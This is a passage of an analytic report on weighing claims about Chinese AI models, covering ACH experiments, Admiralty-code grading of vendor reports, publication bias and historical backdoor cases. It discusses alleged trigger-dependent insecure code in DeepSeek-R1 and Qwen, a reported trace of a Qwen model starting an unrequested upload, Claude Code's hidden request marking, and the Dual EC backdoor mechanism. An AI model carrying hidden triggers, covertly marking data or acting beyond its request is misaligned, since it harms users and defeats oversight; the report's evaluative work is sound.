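Many experiments on these biases have had fewer than 50 participants, and Whitesmith argues that this doesn't automatically make them too weak. She is right if the effects are large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

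15.7 / d²

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.43, like the one in the tribe experiment, would take about 85 people per group, more than three times as many as the experiment had.

Karvetski and Mandel recruited a larger sample online, 227 Canadian graduates. Participants decided whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence on each suspect was a background check, which described one answer as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with the kind of reliability grades that intelligence services use. Participants first wrote down the probability they attached to each term and grade. There was no true answer, so the researchers measured whether people's judgements were consistent with one another and with Bayes' rule.

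| Test | Result | Effect of ACH |
|---|---|---|
| The final choice matches the higher probability | In 74% of cases | None clear (d = 0.15) |
| Two cases with the roles reversed get the same probabilities | Off by 22 points with ACH, 18 without | Slightly worse (d = 0.20) |
| The two probabilities add up to 100% | 13 to 21 points too high | None clear |
| The favoured answer matches Bayes' rule | In 65% of cases | None clear (d = 0.06) |

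People in both groups were also too cautious. Their probabilities, scaled to add up to 100%, were on average only 13 percentage points away from an even split. Applying Bayes' rule to their own figures would have put them 33 points away.

ACH users gave weight even to uninformative evidence. A claim from an informant who is as likely to be wrong as right should make no difference, but in the matrix it had about 30% of the effect of a completely certain claim. Three such informants could therefore nearly cancel out one who is always right. The researchers didn't measure this in the other group, so ACH may not be the cause.

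In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021) taught ACH to some of their 191 law students and gave the others general information about biases. All the students then received a criminal case with a main suspect. Each could choose evidence by asking 6 of 24 questions, half of which would produce incriminating information and half exonerating. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions, so there was again no confirmation bias to remove. The groups also gave similar estimates of the suspect's guilt, but only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

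The layout of the matrix may also matter. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same evidence in one of three forms: an ordinary ACH matrix, a matrix with the explanations down the side, or plain text. One task had two possible answers, and people who counted only supporting evidence would choose the wrong one. The group with the explanations down the side was the least likely to choose it. The overall effect of the format was small to medium, and the ordinary ACH matrix showed no advantage over text. Swapping the rows and columns is easy, so it is worth trying, but one experiment with two explanations is weak evidence that it helps.

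In a second study, the same researchers tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets who used no particular technique. About 66% weighed the evidence for and against each explanation, 19% relied on supporting evidence and 15% on contradicting evidence. The researchers then lowered the credibility of some evidence. Among those who weighed both sides, 98% changed their answer, compared with 73% of those who relied on supporting evidence and 33% of those who relied on contradicting evidence. The last group, which used ACH's own rule, was the least sensitive to credibility, but it had only nine members.

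*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), by John Wilcox and David Mandel, covers six experiments and concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm. Wilcox and Mandel advise intelligence agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel helped run several of the experiments, so he was partly reviewing his own work. However, Whitesmith and the teams behind the battleship and law-student experiments worked separately from him, and they also found no reliable benefit.

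### How can a careful procedure make judgement worse?

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) criticise structured techniques in general. Each step in a technique requires another judgement, which may vary from person to person or from day to day. Intelligence agencies tend to assume that breaking a problem into steps makes judgement more reliable, and the critics call the failure to consider this variation "noise neglect". Chang and colleagues would expect the slightly lower reliability that Karvetski and Mandel found with ACH.

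In an example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against explanation A and three count somewhat more strongly against B. They differ only in how strong evidence must be before they give it a double minus.

| Analyst's standard for a double minus | Score for A | Score for B | Favoured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −5 | −6 | A |
| Medium | −5 | −5 | Neither |
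| High | −5 | −3 | B |

The analysts agree about the evidence but reach three different conclusions, and the totals give no hint of the reason.

The second problem is overcorrection. A technique that counters one bias may push people into the opposite one, for example from overconfidence into underconfidence. Analysts using ACH look for reasons to reject an explanation, so they could reject a true one because a few facts don't seem to fit it. Agencies would notice this only if they measured errors in both directions, and they have rarely measured errors in either direction.

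A matrix can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. In an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), which Karvetski and Mandel summarise, ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. The DeepSeek matrix has overlapping rows, which could lead people to make the same mistake.

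### Two cheaper repairs

Mandel and colleagues also tried improving the analysts' probabilities after the analysts had finished. The first repair makes each person's probabilities add up to 100% while changing them as little as possible. Suppose that an analyst gives the four tribes 40%, 40%, 60% and 40%, a total of 180%. The excess is 80 points, so the repair takes 20 from each:

(40, 40, 60, 40) → (20, 20, 40, 20)

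The ranking stays the same, but the average error falls from 20 points to 8.5. In the experiment, this arithmetic improved accuracy more than ACH did and nearly eliminated the gap between the two groups. The second repair is to average several people's corrected probabilities.

| Method | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Analysts with ACH | 26 |
| Analysts without ACH | 21 |
| All 50 analysts | 23 |
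| The same, after making each person's probabilities add up | 15 |
| The same, after also averaging all 50 people | 9 |
| Answering 25% for every tribe | 13 |

The two repairs together cut the error by 61%, and the first alone cut it by 35%. But these figures overstate how much the repairs help. The last row shows that someone who knew nothing and gave every tribe 25% would have beaten the typical analyst even after the first repair. Averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, which reduces the error in this task whether or not people know anything. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount.

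But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, and averaging random numbers didn't. The answers therefore contained some information that individual errors had obscured. Most of the reduction in error came from averaging just three people's answers, so even a small team could use averaging.

Averaging won't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If all three members of a team overlook how rare sabotage is, so will their average.

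Training in probability may help analysts make choices that match their own probability ratings. Karvetski and Mandel report an earlier experiment in which only 53% of intelligence analysts consistently chose the explanation they had rated more probable. After brief training in Bayes' rule, 83% did.

### What the experiments mostly left out

ACH may have benefits that these experiments could not detect. For example, it requires analysts to list the possible explanations, which may help them think of one they would otherwise have missed. The tribe, graffiti and battleship tasks could not test this because they supplied the explanations. This benefit could matter a lot for claims about AI models, because a reader who has only heard of sabotage may never consider a biased grader.

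Another argument for ACH is that it leaves an audit trail, which was part of Heuer's case for using it on controversial issues. Dhami and colleagues found that 9 of 25 ACH users reached conclusions that didn't match their own matrix. This weakens the argument somewhat, because those matrices didn't record the real reasons for the conclusions. Still, a reviewer could see the mismatch and ask about it, which is harder with an unwritten argument.

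Some evidence suggests that a more detailed record helps. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of 20 students that compared ACH with a version that also asked for premises and critical questions. Students who used the extended version stated their assumptions more explicitly, and their reasoning was easier to repeat. The comparison doesn't show whether their conclusions were more accurate, or whether ordinary ACH is better than a well-written memo.

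Heuer also thought a shared matrix would help teams find exactly where they disagree. In one experiment, nine teams of three students used a collaborative version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in all of them and was stronger in teams whose members began with similar views. Since every team used ACH, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it. But the difference between the teams suggests that choosing people with different views matters.

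### ACH with AI models

Researchers have begun to build ACH into AI tools. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models generate hypotheses, lists ACH among analytic skills such as brainstorming and checking assumptions. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that helps people compare rival judgements against a collection of documents. Its creators evaluated it using example cases from intelligence, law and medicine, and feedback from experts. These evaluations can show that a tool is usable, but not that its users reach more accurate conclusions. No published experiment appears to have compared the accuracy of AI models with and without ACH on the same problems.

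An AI model could probably fix one weakness by applying the same scoring rule to every piece of evidence, which only one of the 25 British analysts managed to do. But perfect consistency would still have produced the three-way tie between the tribes, so the scoring rule also needs to change.

*Analytic Abduction* (2026) addresses a different gap in ACH, which leaves the analyst to decide when the evidence is strong enough to settle on an explanation. The paper proposes an explicit threshold that an explanation must reach and a separate condition for how it must compare with its rivals. This could stop a team from announcing a winner that leads by a single minus, as long as the numbers used in the rule are sound.

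An inquiry into a Chinese model would also have to choose its AI assistant carefully. *GroundWork* used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to extract the structure of arguments from documents, which would be an awkward choice for a dispute about Qwen. Ten answers from the same model would mostly reflect the same tendencies, and running several models would help only if they made different mistakes.

### From a short task to a months-long inquiry

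The laboratory tasks took a few hours at most. An inquiry into DeepSeek-R1 could take months, and the investigators would have to come up with their own explanations, check their sources and decide what to test next. Mandel and colleagues accept that real problems are less clear than those in their study, but see no reason why ACH should help with hard problems if it doesn't help with easy ones.

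This is convincing for the scoring, because more time doesn't supply the missing priors. More evidence may even make the scoring worse, because more of it is likely to overlap.

The argument is weaker for the choice of tests. The British analysts had all the evidence in front of them, so recognising the most useful trait didn't help them learn more. Investigators who recognise that blind grading would expose a biased judge can do the blind grading. ACH's clearest benefit in the experiments, a better sense of which evidence is useful, could therefore be worth more in a real inquiry than in the laboratory. The law students did choose their questions, and ACH brought no visible improvement, but most of them didn't use the matrix.

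How biases develop over months is harder to determine. Whitesmith's chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects* combines the results of many experiments and finds no compelling evidence that these biases affect intelligence analysis differently from other analysis. It also finds that the amount of information, reliance on memory and accountability probably influence serial position effects. A long inquiry differs from a short task in all three, and these differences may affect the biases in different directions.

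A sensible compromise is to use ACH to list explanations and choose tests, but not to decide which explanation is most likely. For that, at least three people can estimate the probabilities separately, preferably before discussing them, and average their estimates. The question must have only one right answer, such as which cause accounts for most of the rise in insecure code. If it asks only which causes are present, the probabilities need not add up to 100%, because a model could have both a compliance side effect and a biased grader.

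The repair itself needs some care when one explanation is unlikely. Suppose that someone gives sabotage 5%, a compliance side effect 70%, prompt sensitivity 60%, and error or chance 25%, for a total of 160%. Subtracting the same amount from each would push sabotage below zero, so the repair would set it to exactly 0%. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence could then raise it, not even a signed order. Dividing each figure by the total avoids this:

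5% / 160% = about 3%

In the tribe experiment, dividing was also slightly more accurate than subtracting, with an average error of 13 points instead of 15.

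## How much should a vendor's report count?

Averaging several people's estimates helps little if they all trust a report too much. Intelligence services use a pair of grades, called the Admiralty code or NATO system, to record how far they trust a report. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code in the Second World War. Wikipedia's *Admiralty code* lists NATO members and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, among the code's users. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends it for intelligence about cyberattacks, which is CrowdStrike's field.

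### One grade for the source, another for the information

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: reliable most of the time | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: more often unreliable than reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: no basis for judging the source | 6: no basis for judging the claim |

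*The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, by pangearesearch, explains that the letter in a rating reflects the source's history and the number reflects the particular report. For example, a report rated B2 comes from a source with a good record and fits what else is known, but nobody has independently confirmed it. An F is the right grade for a source that nobody has used before, and does not mean the source is unreliable.

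The source's letter grade is separate from the claim's number grade because reliable sources make mistakes and unreliable ones are sometimes right. If graders base the number on the letter, a reader who sees both counts the source's reputation twice and cannot tell whether anyone checked the claim.

### Do people keep the grades apart?

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a 1968 US Army study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from a field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports were graded. Of those, 87% had a matching letter and number, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were graded B2.

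Such heavy use of B2 would produce many matches even if the graders had judged source and information separately, but in at most about 69% of cases, so it can't explain all of them. Some of the remaining link is reasonable, since reliable sources tend to be right. If an analyst knows nothing else about a report, the source's record is the best guide to whether it is true.

In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course graded reports for which their instructors had a model answer. The officers' letter grades differed from the model answer about 15% of the time, and their number grades about 49% of the time. A flow chart of simple questions didn't help.

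Samet then tested 37 Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. He gave them one half of a grade and asked how likely each possible other half was. Ten captains treated the letter and number as unrelated, as the Army's manual required. The other 27 expected them to match. He also asked how likely a report with each combination of grades was to be true. These are some of the average answers:

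| Information | Source A | Source C | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: confirmed | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| 3: possibly true | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| 5: improbable | 38% | 25% | 14% |

The captains gave the number much more weight than the letter. They thought a confirmed report from an unreliable source was about twice as likely to be true as an improbable one from a completely reliable source.

They largely agreed on how to rank the combinations, but not on what any grade meant. Some took "possibly true" to mean a 40% chance and others 80%, and "fairly reliable" had the same range. In odds, that is a sixfold difference, from 2 to 3 up to 4 to 1. A grader and a reader can therefore take the same two-character grade to mean very different probabilities.

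### Newer studies and proposed replacements

*Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people interpret the grades consistently. Analysts judged the same grades twice, and their two answers differed more when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1, than when they agreed.

In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on the earlier finding that conflicting grades produce the least consistent answers. The earlier scoring rule tended to give smaller errors to answers near 0% or 100%, which are the answers people tend to give for grades such as A1 and E5. The team used a new rule to score answers from 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Conflicting grades no longer produced the least consistent answers,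 and among the analysts, matching grades did. Applying the new rule to the 2023 data gave similar results. But the new rule mildly penalises extreme answers, so it may be biased in the opposite direction, and the researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

They also found that analysts gave the source and the information roughly equal weight when asked how accurate the information was, but gave the source more weight when asked how trustworthy the same information was. "Is this accurate?" is therefore probably a better question to ask about a vendor's claim than "Can I trust this?"

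Samet suggested replacing the two grades with a single probability that the report is true, while keeping the source's record on file. This would remove the confusion over words such as "possibly", although graders would still have to learn to give accurate probabilities. Kelly and colleagues describe several newer proposals. Irwin and Mandel drew up a list of questions for analysts to ask about each report, and later suggested combining the judgements of many people. Icard proposed a nine-category grid that rates the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false. This grid suits vendors quite well, because an honest firm can still run an imprecise test. No one has yet tested whether any of these systems works better than the Admiralty code.

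### What can outsiders check about the vendors?

Four firms produced the main claims about insecure code and the attempted upload.

| Firm | How it ran the suspect model | What outsiders can examine | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Downloaded weights | The customers and phrases it tried, but not the results for each | Security products |
| Booz Allen | Online services, according to a representative | Its customer descriptions and relative changes, but not the underlying rates | Work for the US government |
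| Hirundo | Downloaded weights | A public benchmark and the retrained model | The retraining it tested |
| Cohere | Downloaded weights | One trace, the raw output and a script for its later experiments | Competing models |

A source's letter should come from its record, but none of the four firms appears to have published earlier tests of this kind that outsiders later confirmed or refuted. Under a strict reading of the code, each firm therefore gets an F.

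CrowdStrike has experience tracking hacking groups, but measuring how a language model responds to the word "Tibet" takes different skills. Some analysts would give it a B for reliability because of that experience. Samet suggested grading a source's reliability separately for each category of information it provides, so that its reputation in one field doesn't carry over to another.

The numbers are more informative because they can differ between claims from the same firm. These grades seem reasonable:

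| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 often refuses to write code for Falun Gong (CrowdStrike) | 2 | The effect is large and fits separate research on R1's censorship |
| R1 writes weaker code for Tibetans (CrowdStrike) | 3 | The effect is small and nobody has reproduced it |
| Qwen3-Coder writes weaker code for a US agency (Booz Allen) | 3 | Hirundo found something similar, but the rates are secret |
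| Removing party alignment closed the gaps (Hirundo) | 3 | No model received unrelated training for comparison |
| A Qwen model started an upload that nobody had requested (Cohere) | 2 | The trace is public, but it records a single case |

### Why an interest matters

All four firms could gain from their findings. Fear of insecure code helps sell security products, and a company that worries about Qwen might buy Cohere's models or Hirundo's retraining. Booz Allen's main customer is a government that regards Chinese AI as a threat.

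A firm's stake in the result affects how likely it is to report a problem that isn't there. Even an honest firm may choose the most dramatic comparison, stop testing when the result looks good, or check a disappointing result more carefully than a welcome one.

Suppose that a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and that a firm would report it 80% of the time if it were. How far the report should raise that 20% depends on how often the firm would also report it if it were false. The figures are invented:

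| Chance of the report if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (careful, with no stake) | 16 | 80% |
| 20% (some bias) | 4 | 50% |
| 80% (would report it regardless) | 1 | 20% |

In the worst case in the table, the report provides no evidence either way, so the probability stays at 20%. It would fall below 20% only if the firm were more likely to report the claim when it was false than when it was true. "They would say that, wouldn't they?" is therefore a reason to give a report less weight, but not evidence that the report is wrong.

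A vendor's interests can also make a statement more credible if the statement goes against them. CrowdStrike could have attracted more attention by accusing DeepSeek of sabotage, but it called that unlikely. Booz Allen reported that Moonshot's Kimi had a lower vulnerability score than Anthropic's Claude, which didn't help its case against Chinese models. Such statements deserve only some extra weight, because caution also protects a firm's reputation and lowers its risk of a lawsuit.

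A firm's motives matter less the more outsiders can check its claims. Hirundo has released its retrained model on Hugging Face, as Luria notes. The release is an advertisement, but it also lets anyone build the same apps with the original and retrained models and compare the results.

### The tests that nobody publishes

Firms rarely announce that they looked for a problem and found none, so a reader can misjudge a report even if the firm that wrote it did everything right.

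Suppose that 20 firms each test a model that has no flaw, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one firm gets a false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If firms publish only positive results, the public will probably see one alarming report and none of the 19 or so tests that found nothing. That report may still describe its own test accurately, including the 5% false alarm rate.

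A second alarming report is less reassuring than it seems:

| Firms that run a test | At least one false report | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |

With 20 firms, two or more false reports would appear about a quarter of the time. But if a particular second firm sets out to repeat the first firm's test and commits to publishing whatever it finds, the chance that it also gets a false alarm is only 5%, however many others have tried.

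Some models may actually have the flaw. Suppose each of the 20 firms tests a different model, two of the models are flawed, and a test detects a real flaw 80% of the time. On average, the firms would publish 1.6 correct reports (2 × 80%) and 0.9 false ones (18 × 5%). About 36% of the published reports would be wrong, even though each test has a false alarm rate of only 5%.

Nobody knows how many firms have looked for political triggers in code, so the real figure could be better or worse. The filter also matters much more for borderline results than for overwhelming ones. If a result had a one-in-a-million chance of being a false alarm, having 20 firms run the test would raise that to only 20 in a million. Unpublished tests are therefore a serious concern for the gaps in code security, most of which only just reached significance, but not for R1's refusals to help Falun Gong. They don't cast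 doubt on Cohere's trace either, because it records a single event, not an average.

If a vendor announces a test in advance, readers don't have to allow for the chance that it would have published only a positive finding. Developers have the opposite incentive. If DeepSeek or Alibaba tested its own models and found a political trigger, it would have little reason to publish the result.

### How a doubtful claim hardens

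CrowdStrike's researchers doubted that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, but later accounts of their study leave less room for doubt.

VentureBeat wrote of the censorship in R1's weights: "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it. It said nothing." That is fair for the censorship, which DeepSeek probably did train into the model. But the article treats the insecure code as part of the same design and leaves out CrowdStrike's doubts about intent. It also calls the web app for Uyghurs a "smoking gun" and reports that the security flaws disappeared when the request was neutral, although CrowdStrike said the neutral version still had milder flaws.

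Eleven months after CrowdStrike published, Luria described its study and Booz Allen's as "early evidence of backdoors". Neither firm had claimed to find one. In Luria's defence, some people in security use "backdoor" for any weakness that depends on a trigger, whatever caused it. The article also uses the phrase "whatever the cause" when it compares Qwen3-Coder to a sleeper agent. But most readers will assume a backdoor is something a person put there. As a claim about deliberate sabotage, "early evidence of backdoors" deserves a 4 at best.

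CrowdStrike had tested R1's downloaded weights before Hirundo's study, and VentureBeat had reported that the behaviour was in them. Yet Luria also writes that neither earlier team could show where the behaviour is located, which makes Hirundo's study look like the first to trace it to a model's weights.

Small changes in wording add up, even if nobody lies. A journalist drops a caveat to save space, a marketing team picks a stronger noun, and the next writer cites the stronger version. The simplest defence is to read what the first report's authors wrote about the cause.

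### When does a second report add anything?

Repetition can also make one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose that a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, and that a report makes it five times as likely in odds. Two more reports with the same strength would then have this effect:

| Reports | If they are independent | If the later ones only cite the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
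| 2 | 74% | 36% |
| 3 | 93% | 36% |

You can tell which column applies by asking what the second author would have written if the first had been wrong. VentureBeat would have published much the same article even if CrowdStrike had been wrong, because it relied on CrowdStrike's figures. The article therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence.

Hirundo's summary of CrowdStrike's work adds no evidence, but its own experiment does, because a mistake by CrowdStrike would not have changed how easy the apps were to hack. The experiment only partly confirms CrowdStrike's finding, since Hirundo tested a different model on a different task.

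Separate experiments can share a flaw. Luria notes that Hirundo took one of its neutral customers, a local football fan club, from Booz Allen's study. If models write unusually secure code for football clubs, both firms could overestimate how much naming other customers harms the code's security.

The Admiralty code reserves its best information grade, 1, for confirmed reports, and the US Army field manual quoted in *Intelligence source and information reliability* specifies that the confirmation must come from independent sources. Samet raised the case of a few sources that confirm one another's highly improbable story. If they all heard it from the same person, a grade of 1 would be badly wrong.

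### China's warning about Claude Code

On 8 July 2026 China's National Vulnerability Database, a government body overseen by the industry ministry, made a similar accusation against an American company, warning of a "security backdoor" in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. According to *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the database said the tool could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without their consent. It called the threat severe and told users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) lists the affected versions as 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, released between April and late June.

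The evidence had come from developers about a week earlier. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026), by a pseudonymous developer, describes a function that altered the date in the system prompt. *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the marking worked. The tool checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the web address it was using matched a list of 147 entries. The list included Chinese technology companies, AI laboratories and many services that relay requests to Claude.

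If the time zone was Chinese, the date changed from 2026-06-30 to 2026/06/30. If the address was on the list, the apostrophe in "Today's date" became one of three near-identical characters, depending on the kind of match. Anthropic had disguised the code and left it out of the release notes. Agentpedia adds that the tool did this only when a user had set it to use a server other than Anthropic's, and that a second developer reproduced the finding.

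Two date formats and four apostrophes, counting the ordinary one, allow eight combinations:

2 × 4 = 8

Each request could therefore carry three hidden bits, enough to answer three yes-or-no questions. That could suggest that a user is in China or works with a Chinese AI laboratory, but it is far too little to carry a file or a street address. Anthropic might still learn more by combining the marks with other information it holds about an account.

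Thariq Shihipar, a member of the Claude Code team, replied on X before the official warning. According to 杨's report, he called the marking an experiment that began in March to stop people from reselling accounts and to guard against rival developers distilling Claude. He said the team now had better defences and was already removing the code. After the warning, Chow writes, Anthropic added that people in China were not supposed to be using the product.

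That reply doesn't explain why Anthropic hid the marking. Anthropic probably did so because resellers could easily have removed a mark they knew about, but the secrecy also kept ordinary users from knowing. Penligent, a security company, points out that Anthropic has published no technical account of how its servers processed the marks or how long it kept the data. Penligent finds neither "backdoor" nor "hidden tracker" an entirely satisfactory name.

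Several parties stood to gain from the warning. Chang (2026) reports in *Beyond Claude Code* that analysts expected more Chinese developers to switch to local tools, such as ByteDance's Trae and Alibaba's Qoder. Alibaba had told its staff the week before that it would ban Claude Code. It was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had accused Alibaba-affiliated entities of a huge distillation campaign in June, according to *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026).

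The warning also suited Beijing's policy of technological self-reliance. People's Daily Online's *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), an editorial from the state-run Global Times, uses the case to argue for Chinese control of the whole supply chain and praises China's open models. The claim is stronger in this version too, comparing Claude Code to a repairman who secretly goes through a customer's documents and belongings, whereas the code that developers described checked a time zone and a web address.

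The number of news reports is a poor measure of how well supported the warning was. The CBS News story and the ChinaTechNews article quoted above are probably one report, because they share a headline and the ChinaTechNews text refers to questions from the news agency AFP. The database may not have added independent evidence either. According to its entry, the detection was its own, but it lists the same range of versions as a Reddit post from the week before. The ranges would also match if both were based on correct checks of the software.

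The database gets an F as a source on foreign AI tools by the standard used for the vendors, and it has at least as strong an interest as they do. But the claim that Claude Code secretly marked some users with links to China deserves a 1, because two developers found the code and Anthropic admitted writing it. The claim of a severe threat deserves a 3 or a 4, since nobody has shown that the marks exposed anyone's files or gave Anthropic control of a computer.

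The marking was in the ordinary software around the model, not in its weights, so it was not a planted backdoor. It was deliberate, though, and nobody has shown the same of R1's weaker code or Qwen's upload. Anthropic's commercial motive explains the marking without any order from the US government, and the press accounts of the warning mention no evidence of such an order.

Thereallo, the pseudonymous developer, would also have started with an F. The finding rose to a 1 within days because anyone with the same version could open the same file and look for the same function. CrowdStrike is far better known, but a year later its result for Tibet is still rated 3, because checking it requires thousands of programs and a careful grader.

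## What base rate should such a claim start from?

Readers who agree about CrowdStrike's test can still disagree widely about sabotage, because they start from different priors. The usual way to choose a prior is to look at a reference class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes are known. For example, a doctor judging whether a coughing patient has pneumonia can start from the share of coughing patients who have it.

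Choosing a base rate is difficult because every case belongs to many classes, as the nineteenth-century logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance*. R1's weaker code for Tibetans is one of many odd behaviours of language models, most of which are probably accidents. It also belongs with the many accusations against Chinese technology companies, and with the years of hacking aimed at Tibetan groups. These classes suggest very different starting points. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Nobody has statistics on state-planted backdoors in released language models, which would be the narrowest class here, so the prior has to come from a wider class and some judgement about how this case differs.

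### Different claims, different classes

If someone reports that a chatbot open to the public in China avoids questions about the Tiananmen protests, a starting probability of 95% or more is reasonable, because Chinese rules require such behaviour and the regulator checks for it. The starting probability should be somewhat lower for a model's downloaded weights, because a developer can leave some of the censorship to filters outside the model, and because Frank found little censorship in Kimi-K2.

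Before a model is tested, it is also very likely that some change of wording will affect the security of the code it writes, since researchers have found this in several models. Hardly anyone has compared political phrases with equally odd neutral ones, so we don't know how often the political phrase does more harm. The 20% in this report's first worked example was a guess, and there is still little better to replace it.

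The prior for a government order depends on what the government supposedly ordered. It is fairly high for censorship, since Chinese officials publicly press companies to control political content. There is no similar public record of officials pressing companies to make models write insecure code, so the prior for censorship does not carry over to that claim.

### Backdoors that states did plant

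For a planted backdoor, the closest cases with known outcomes involve older technology. The clearest is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it in 1970 and read many of its customers' messages. The Germans left in about 1993, and the CIA owned it until about 2018. People suspected the company for decades, but public proof came only in 2020, when journalists obtained an internal CIA history of the operation.

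The second case, Dual EC, involves some mathematics. Dual EC is a method of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on, and the US standards agency NIST approved it in 2006. It uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step the generator has a secret number s. It publishes most of the point sQ as its output and uses the point sP to make its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take an output and calculate:

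d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

This gives them the generator's next secret number, from which they can compute all later output. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Nobody else can feasibly work out d from P and Q.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007 but could not show that anyone knew d. The evidence about the US National Security Agency (NSA) came in 2013, when the New York Times reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened anything. The case is very well documented, though the NSA has never admitted to planting a backdoor.

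A state can also do this without the developer's help. In 2020 investigators discovered malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the updates. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Russia denied it.

### Charges that stayed unproved

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden tiny spy chips on circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached nearly 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Bloomberg stood by its story, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

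Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, is a more informative case because inspectors could look inside its products. From 2010, a centre in England that Huawei paid for and British officials supervised examined the company's source code. The oversight board's 2019 report describes serious engineering failures, including a product that contained 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The inspectors had the best access anyone outside Huawei is known to have had. Their findings don't rule out a backdoor, but they are a useful precedent for anyone who finds insecure code in a Chinese product and has to guess why it is there.

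Sometimes a backdoor is obviously deliberate but its sponsor remains unknown. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of the project's maintainer and then added a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key could use. Many people suspect a state because of the patience involved, but nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

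*ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up*, by Baines, describes a case from the summer of 2026 in which a Chinese product really did call home. His security company, VulnCheck, found a remote-control program in 20 router models made by Zbtlink. The program starts with the router, runs under a name that resembles part of the operating system, and carries out any command it receives with full administrator rights. Across all 20 models, the routers contact only four addresses, two of them at Alibaba Cloud. Check Point looked for fixed destinations like these in Qwen's replays and didn't find any.

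TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors* reports that Zbtlink denied any malicious intent, called the program an after-sales maintenance feature and withdrew the affected firmware. So both sides agree that the company shipped the program but disagree about its purpose. DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) reports that there is no public evidence that anyone used the feature against customers. VulnCheck showed that the program doesn't check who is sending it commands, so anyone who controlled one of the addresses could take over the routers. An intelligence service would normally want to keep others out, as whoever wrote the XZ backdoor did, though a careless service might not bother.

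| Case | Did someone plant it? | Was a state behind it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Yes | Yes, the US and West Germany | A leaked CIA history |
| Dual EC | Very probably | Very probably the US | Mathematics, leaked documents and a reported payment |
| SolarWinds | Yes | Yes, Russia, according to the US | Malicious code and government attribution |
| XZ Utils | Yes | Not shown | The code and the project's records |
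| Zbtlink routers | Yes, though the company calls it maintenance | Not shown | The firmware |
| Anthropic's marking of Claude Code requests | Yes | Not shown | The code and Anthropic's admission |
| Supermicro chips | Not shown | Not shown | Anonymous sources |
| Huawei equipment in Britain | Not found | British officials thought not | Inspection of the source code |

Technical work established that the program or the weakness existed. To connect Crypto AG and Dual EC with a government, journalists needed documents.

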